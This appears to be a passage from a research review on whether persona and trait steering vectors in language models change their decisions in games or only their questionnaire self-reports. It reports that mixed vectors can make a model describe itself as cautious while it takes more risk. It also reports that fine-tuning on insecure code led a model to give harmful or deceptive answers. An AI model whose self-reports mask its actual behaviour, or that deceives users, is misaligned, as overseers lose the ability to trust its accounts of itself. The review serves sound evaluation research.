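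These convergent results come from people, not models, and they are probably too high. Over three rounds, the researchers revised or replaced scenarios that didn't correlate with the questionnaire, and they haven't yet tested the final set on new people. The criterion also shares content with the questionnaire, because the judge model receives the facet's definition and sample questionnaire items. Four human raters agreed closely with the judge, but they used the same scoring guide.

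The benchmark then tested 14 models with personas that should score 4 or 2 on a trait. For 12 of the models, decisions were further from the target score than self-reports were. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an average error of 0.54 for decisions and 0.31 for self-reports. The paper treats this as a gap between models' knowledge of a persona and their decisions.

The same figures also show that the personas changed the decisions. Claude's decisions missed the high target by 0.73 and the low target by 0.34 on average. Even if every error pointed toward the middle, the two personas would still differ by 2 − 0.73 − 0.34 = 0.93 points, nearly half the intended difference of 2. This minimum is positive for all 14 models. That is fairly strong evidence that personas affect more than questionnaire answers. However, the judge also reads the model's reasons, so a model that explains a choice with "I worry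 about everything" might get a higher neuroticism score even if the number it chose were the same. Scoring the numbers alone would settle whether the choices themselves differ.

Persona prompts based on demographic details had less effect. In the study of answer probabilities, they changed questionnaire scores in ways that resembled differences between real groups of people, but didn't change the probabilities in this way. A description of someone's age or occupation is a much weaker instruction than "be anxious", so the two findings don't conflict. Both are also consistent with the betrayal rates Besta and colleagues obtained with Thinking and Feeling prompts, which described how to decide.

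### Nine ways to build a risk-taking vector

Vectors make a cleaner comparison possible, because researchers can add exactly the same direction while the model fills in a questionnaire and while it makes a decision. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, did this as follows:

1. They built risk-taking vectors with nine methods. Two used instructions for a particular game, and two used the model's own choices in it. Three used descriptions of people who take risks, and two used Big Five profiles that never mention risk.
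2. They added each vector to the middle layers of four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They did so once in the risk-seeking direction and once in reverse, and took the difference between the two results.
3. They measured behaviour in two games. In the card game, the model sees how many of 32 face-down cards carry a loss and says how many it would turn over. In the balloon game, it says how often it would pump up a balloon that earns money with every pump but may burst.
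4. They measured self-reports in separate conversations, with the BFI and with DOSPERT, which asks how likely the respondent is to do 30 risky things. From the BFI they computed how closely the answers matched the Big Five profile of human risk-takers.
5. They repeated everything under 20 conditions and compared the results with those of random directions. An effect counted only if it went the intended way and lay more than 3.5 standard deviations from the random average.

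| Source of the vector | Behavioural effects that counted | Self-report effects that counted |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of risk-takers and Big Five profiles | 0 of 40 | 31 of 40 |
| The model's own choices | 16 of 16 | Typical effect within the random range |
| Instructions for the game | 11 of 16 | 24 of 32 |

Most personality researchers use vectors built from trait descriptions, and in this study those vectors changed only the models' self-reports. One of the five methods behind the first row follows the procedure for building persona vectors. Another uses one description for each area of life that DOSPERT covers, so its success on that questionnaire is partly due to the overlap in content between the descriptions and the questions.

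The vectors built from the model's own choices had by far the largest effect on behaviour, but kept only 7 percent of it on the other game. Kocielnik and colleagues built them by comparing rounds in which the model would turn many cards with rounds in which it would turn few. The first kind presumably had better odds, so the vectors may change the model's estimate of the odds rather than its risk tolerance. Different risk tasks also correlate only weakly in people, so low transfer between two games isn't unique to models.

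Vectors built from the game instructions seemed to affect both behaviour and self-reports. However, one instruction tells the model to flip "as many cards as possible", so its vector may just represent large quantities. The researchers extracted 12 directions for surface features, such as quantities, task wording and answer format, and removed them from each vector. The instruction vectors kept 32 percent of their effect on behaviour, too little to count as an effect at any steering strength, while the vectors built from the model's own choices kept 74 percent. The test may be slightly too harsh on the instruction vectors, because players in these games also take more risk by choosing larger numbers.

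The count of 0 out of 40 also needs careful interpretation. The trait vectors typically shifted self-reports by 6.6 to 8.9 units of the random variation. If behaviour responded a fifth as strongly, as the human correlation of .20 might suggest, it would shift by 1.3 to 1.8 units and still fall short of 3.5. This comparison is rough, because random variation between vectors isn't the same as variation between people. But the median shifts observed in behaviour were 0.7 and 0.4, below even this modest expectation.

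Weak vectors could explain part of the failure. One description of a thrill-seeker, used as a vector at eight times the normal strength, had only about a fifth of the effect on self-reports and 7 percent of the effect on behaviour that it had as a prompt. As with the role vectors that hardly changed Llama's answers, a different layer or contrast might work better. Still, trait descriptions used as prompts also had a much larger effect on the questionnaires than on the games, though they did have some effect on the games.

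The researchers also mixed a vector that changes behaviour with one that changes self-reports. When they reversed the self-report vector, 69 to 89 percent of the mixtures, depending on the model, moved reported and actual risk-taking in opposite directions. Someone could therefore steer a model to describe itself as more cautious while it takes more risk, which would make its questionnaire answers falsely reassuring.

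These results cover one trait and four fairly small models. The outcome was the probability of each possible answer to a single question, without any written reasoning. In the balloon game, the model rarely began its response with a bare number, so valid answers made up only about 4 percent of its probability. This makes the results from that game less certain than those from the card game.

### Vectors that did change choices

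A smaller study from March 2026, *Persona Vectors in Games* (Sun and Zhang, 2026), found that a trait vector can have a large effect on decisions. Sun and Zhang built a vector for altruism in Qwen 2.5 7B from the answers it gave to 50 moral dilemmas with and without instructions to be altruistic. They had the model play six economic games. In one, the Dictator Game, a player receives $100 and decides how much to give to someone else. The model gave an average of $15 without steering and $55 with it.

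The amount given is a much better criterion than a rating of how altruistic the text sounds. It isn't fully independent, because the dilemmas included charitable giving. GPT-4.1-mini also selected the answers for the vector, rated the altruism of the game responses and extracted the decisions. Sun and Zhang acknowledge that this may be circular, but the risk is small for the dollar amounts because a judge's bias has little effect on reading a number.

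Strong steering away from altruism raises a more serious doubt, because it also increased the amounts offered in the Dictator Game and in another game about dividing money. Any large disturbance might push a low offer toward the middle of the scale. Steering with random vectors of the same length would show how much of the rise from $15 to $55 comes from this effect.

The choices and the ratings didn't always agree. In a game about making up for harm, the altruism rating tripled under the strongest steering, while the payment rose by only half. With a forgiveness vector, the rating and the choice moved in opposite directions. The model chose how much money to entrust to a player who had betrayed it before. Under strong steering, it wrote about rebuilding confidence step by step and sent around $30, less than it had sent without the vector. The judge rated these answers highly forgiving, so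 a study that relied on the judge would have reported successful control of forgiveness.

The two studies differ in trait, steering strength, model and answer format, any of which could explain why altruism affected decisions when risk-taking didn't. Sun and Zhang let the model write a justification along with its decision, whereas Kocielnik and colleagues read the answer probabilities directly. If a trait vector works mainly by changing what the model writes, it may affect a choice only when the model writes out some reasoning. Researchers could test this by running the same vector and the same game in both formats.

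*Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) also reports effects beyond self-description. It steered the Big Five traits using features found by a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's activations into simpler parts, and then measured performance on SocialEval, a benchmark of social abilities. Raising conscientiousness improved goal regulation and responsibility management. Raising openness improved creativity and adaptability but worsened responsibility management. The paper reports that these changes match findings about people.

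A benchmark score is a reasonable outside criterion, and the drop in performance with openness makes a general improvement an unlikely explanation. The match with human findings is harder to assess because psychologists have linked each trait to so many outcomes that one can find a supporting study for most patterns. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had predicted the gains and losses before running the benchmark.

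### Predicting what fine-tuning will do

The best-known evidence for persona vectors comes from fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2025, measured how far fine-tuning moved a model's activations along a trait's vector. This shift predicted how much the trait changed in the model's answers. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes the result as showing that the vectors predict and control the personality changes caused by narrow fine-tuning.

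The changes in behavior can be large and unexpected. *Where is the Mind?* describes a model fine-tuned to write insecure code that gave harmful or deceptive answers to half of the evaluation questions, while models fine-tuned on secure code gave no such answers. The paper attributes the difference to a shift along the "evil" direction.

This is a harder test than steering in one respect. Nobody adds the vector to the model, and the training data needn't mention the trait, so the prediction has a real chance of failing. But fine-tuning may sometimes work much like steering. The paper points out that training can in effect add a constant vector b to the residual stream. If b = αv, the trained model behaves exactly as if someone had steered it with v at strength α. A correct prediction would then confirm only what steering had already shown, that a larger α brings out more of the trait.

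The outcome measure is less independent. Kocielnik and colleagues note that research on personality in language models almost always measures only self-reports or generated text. Moskvoretskii and colleagues, for example, used a judge model's score for trait expression to decide whether their vectors still worked after further training. If the judge uses the same description of "evil" that produced the vector, a correlation between its scores and the vector shows that the vector tracks that description in text. Developers can use such a vector to screen training data, but they can't infer from it how the model will act.

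*Where is the Mind?* makes the stronger claim that persona vectors modify behaviour across almost all contexts. Kocielnik and colleagues built a counterexample with the same method: their vector had no clear effect on either game in any of the four models. Developers could also use actions to test the prediction about fine-tuning. They could give each fine-tuned model a set of routine computer tasks, count how often it deletes files without permission, and check whether the shift along the "evil" vector predicts that count better than a shift along a random direction.
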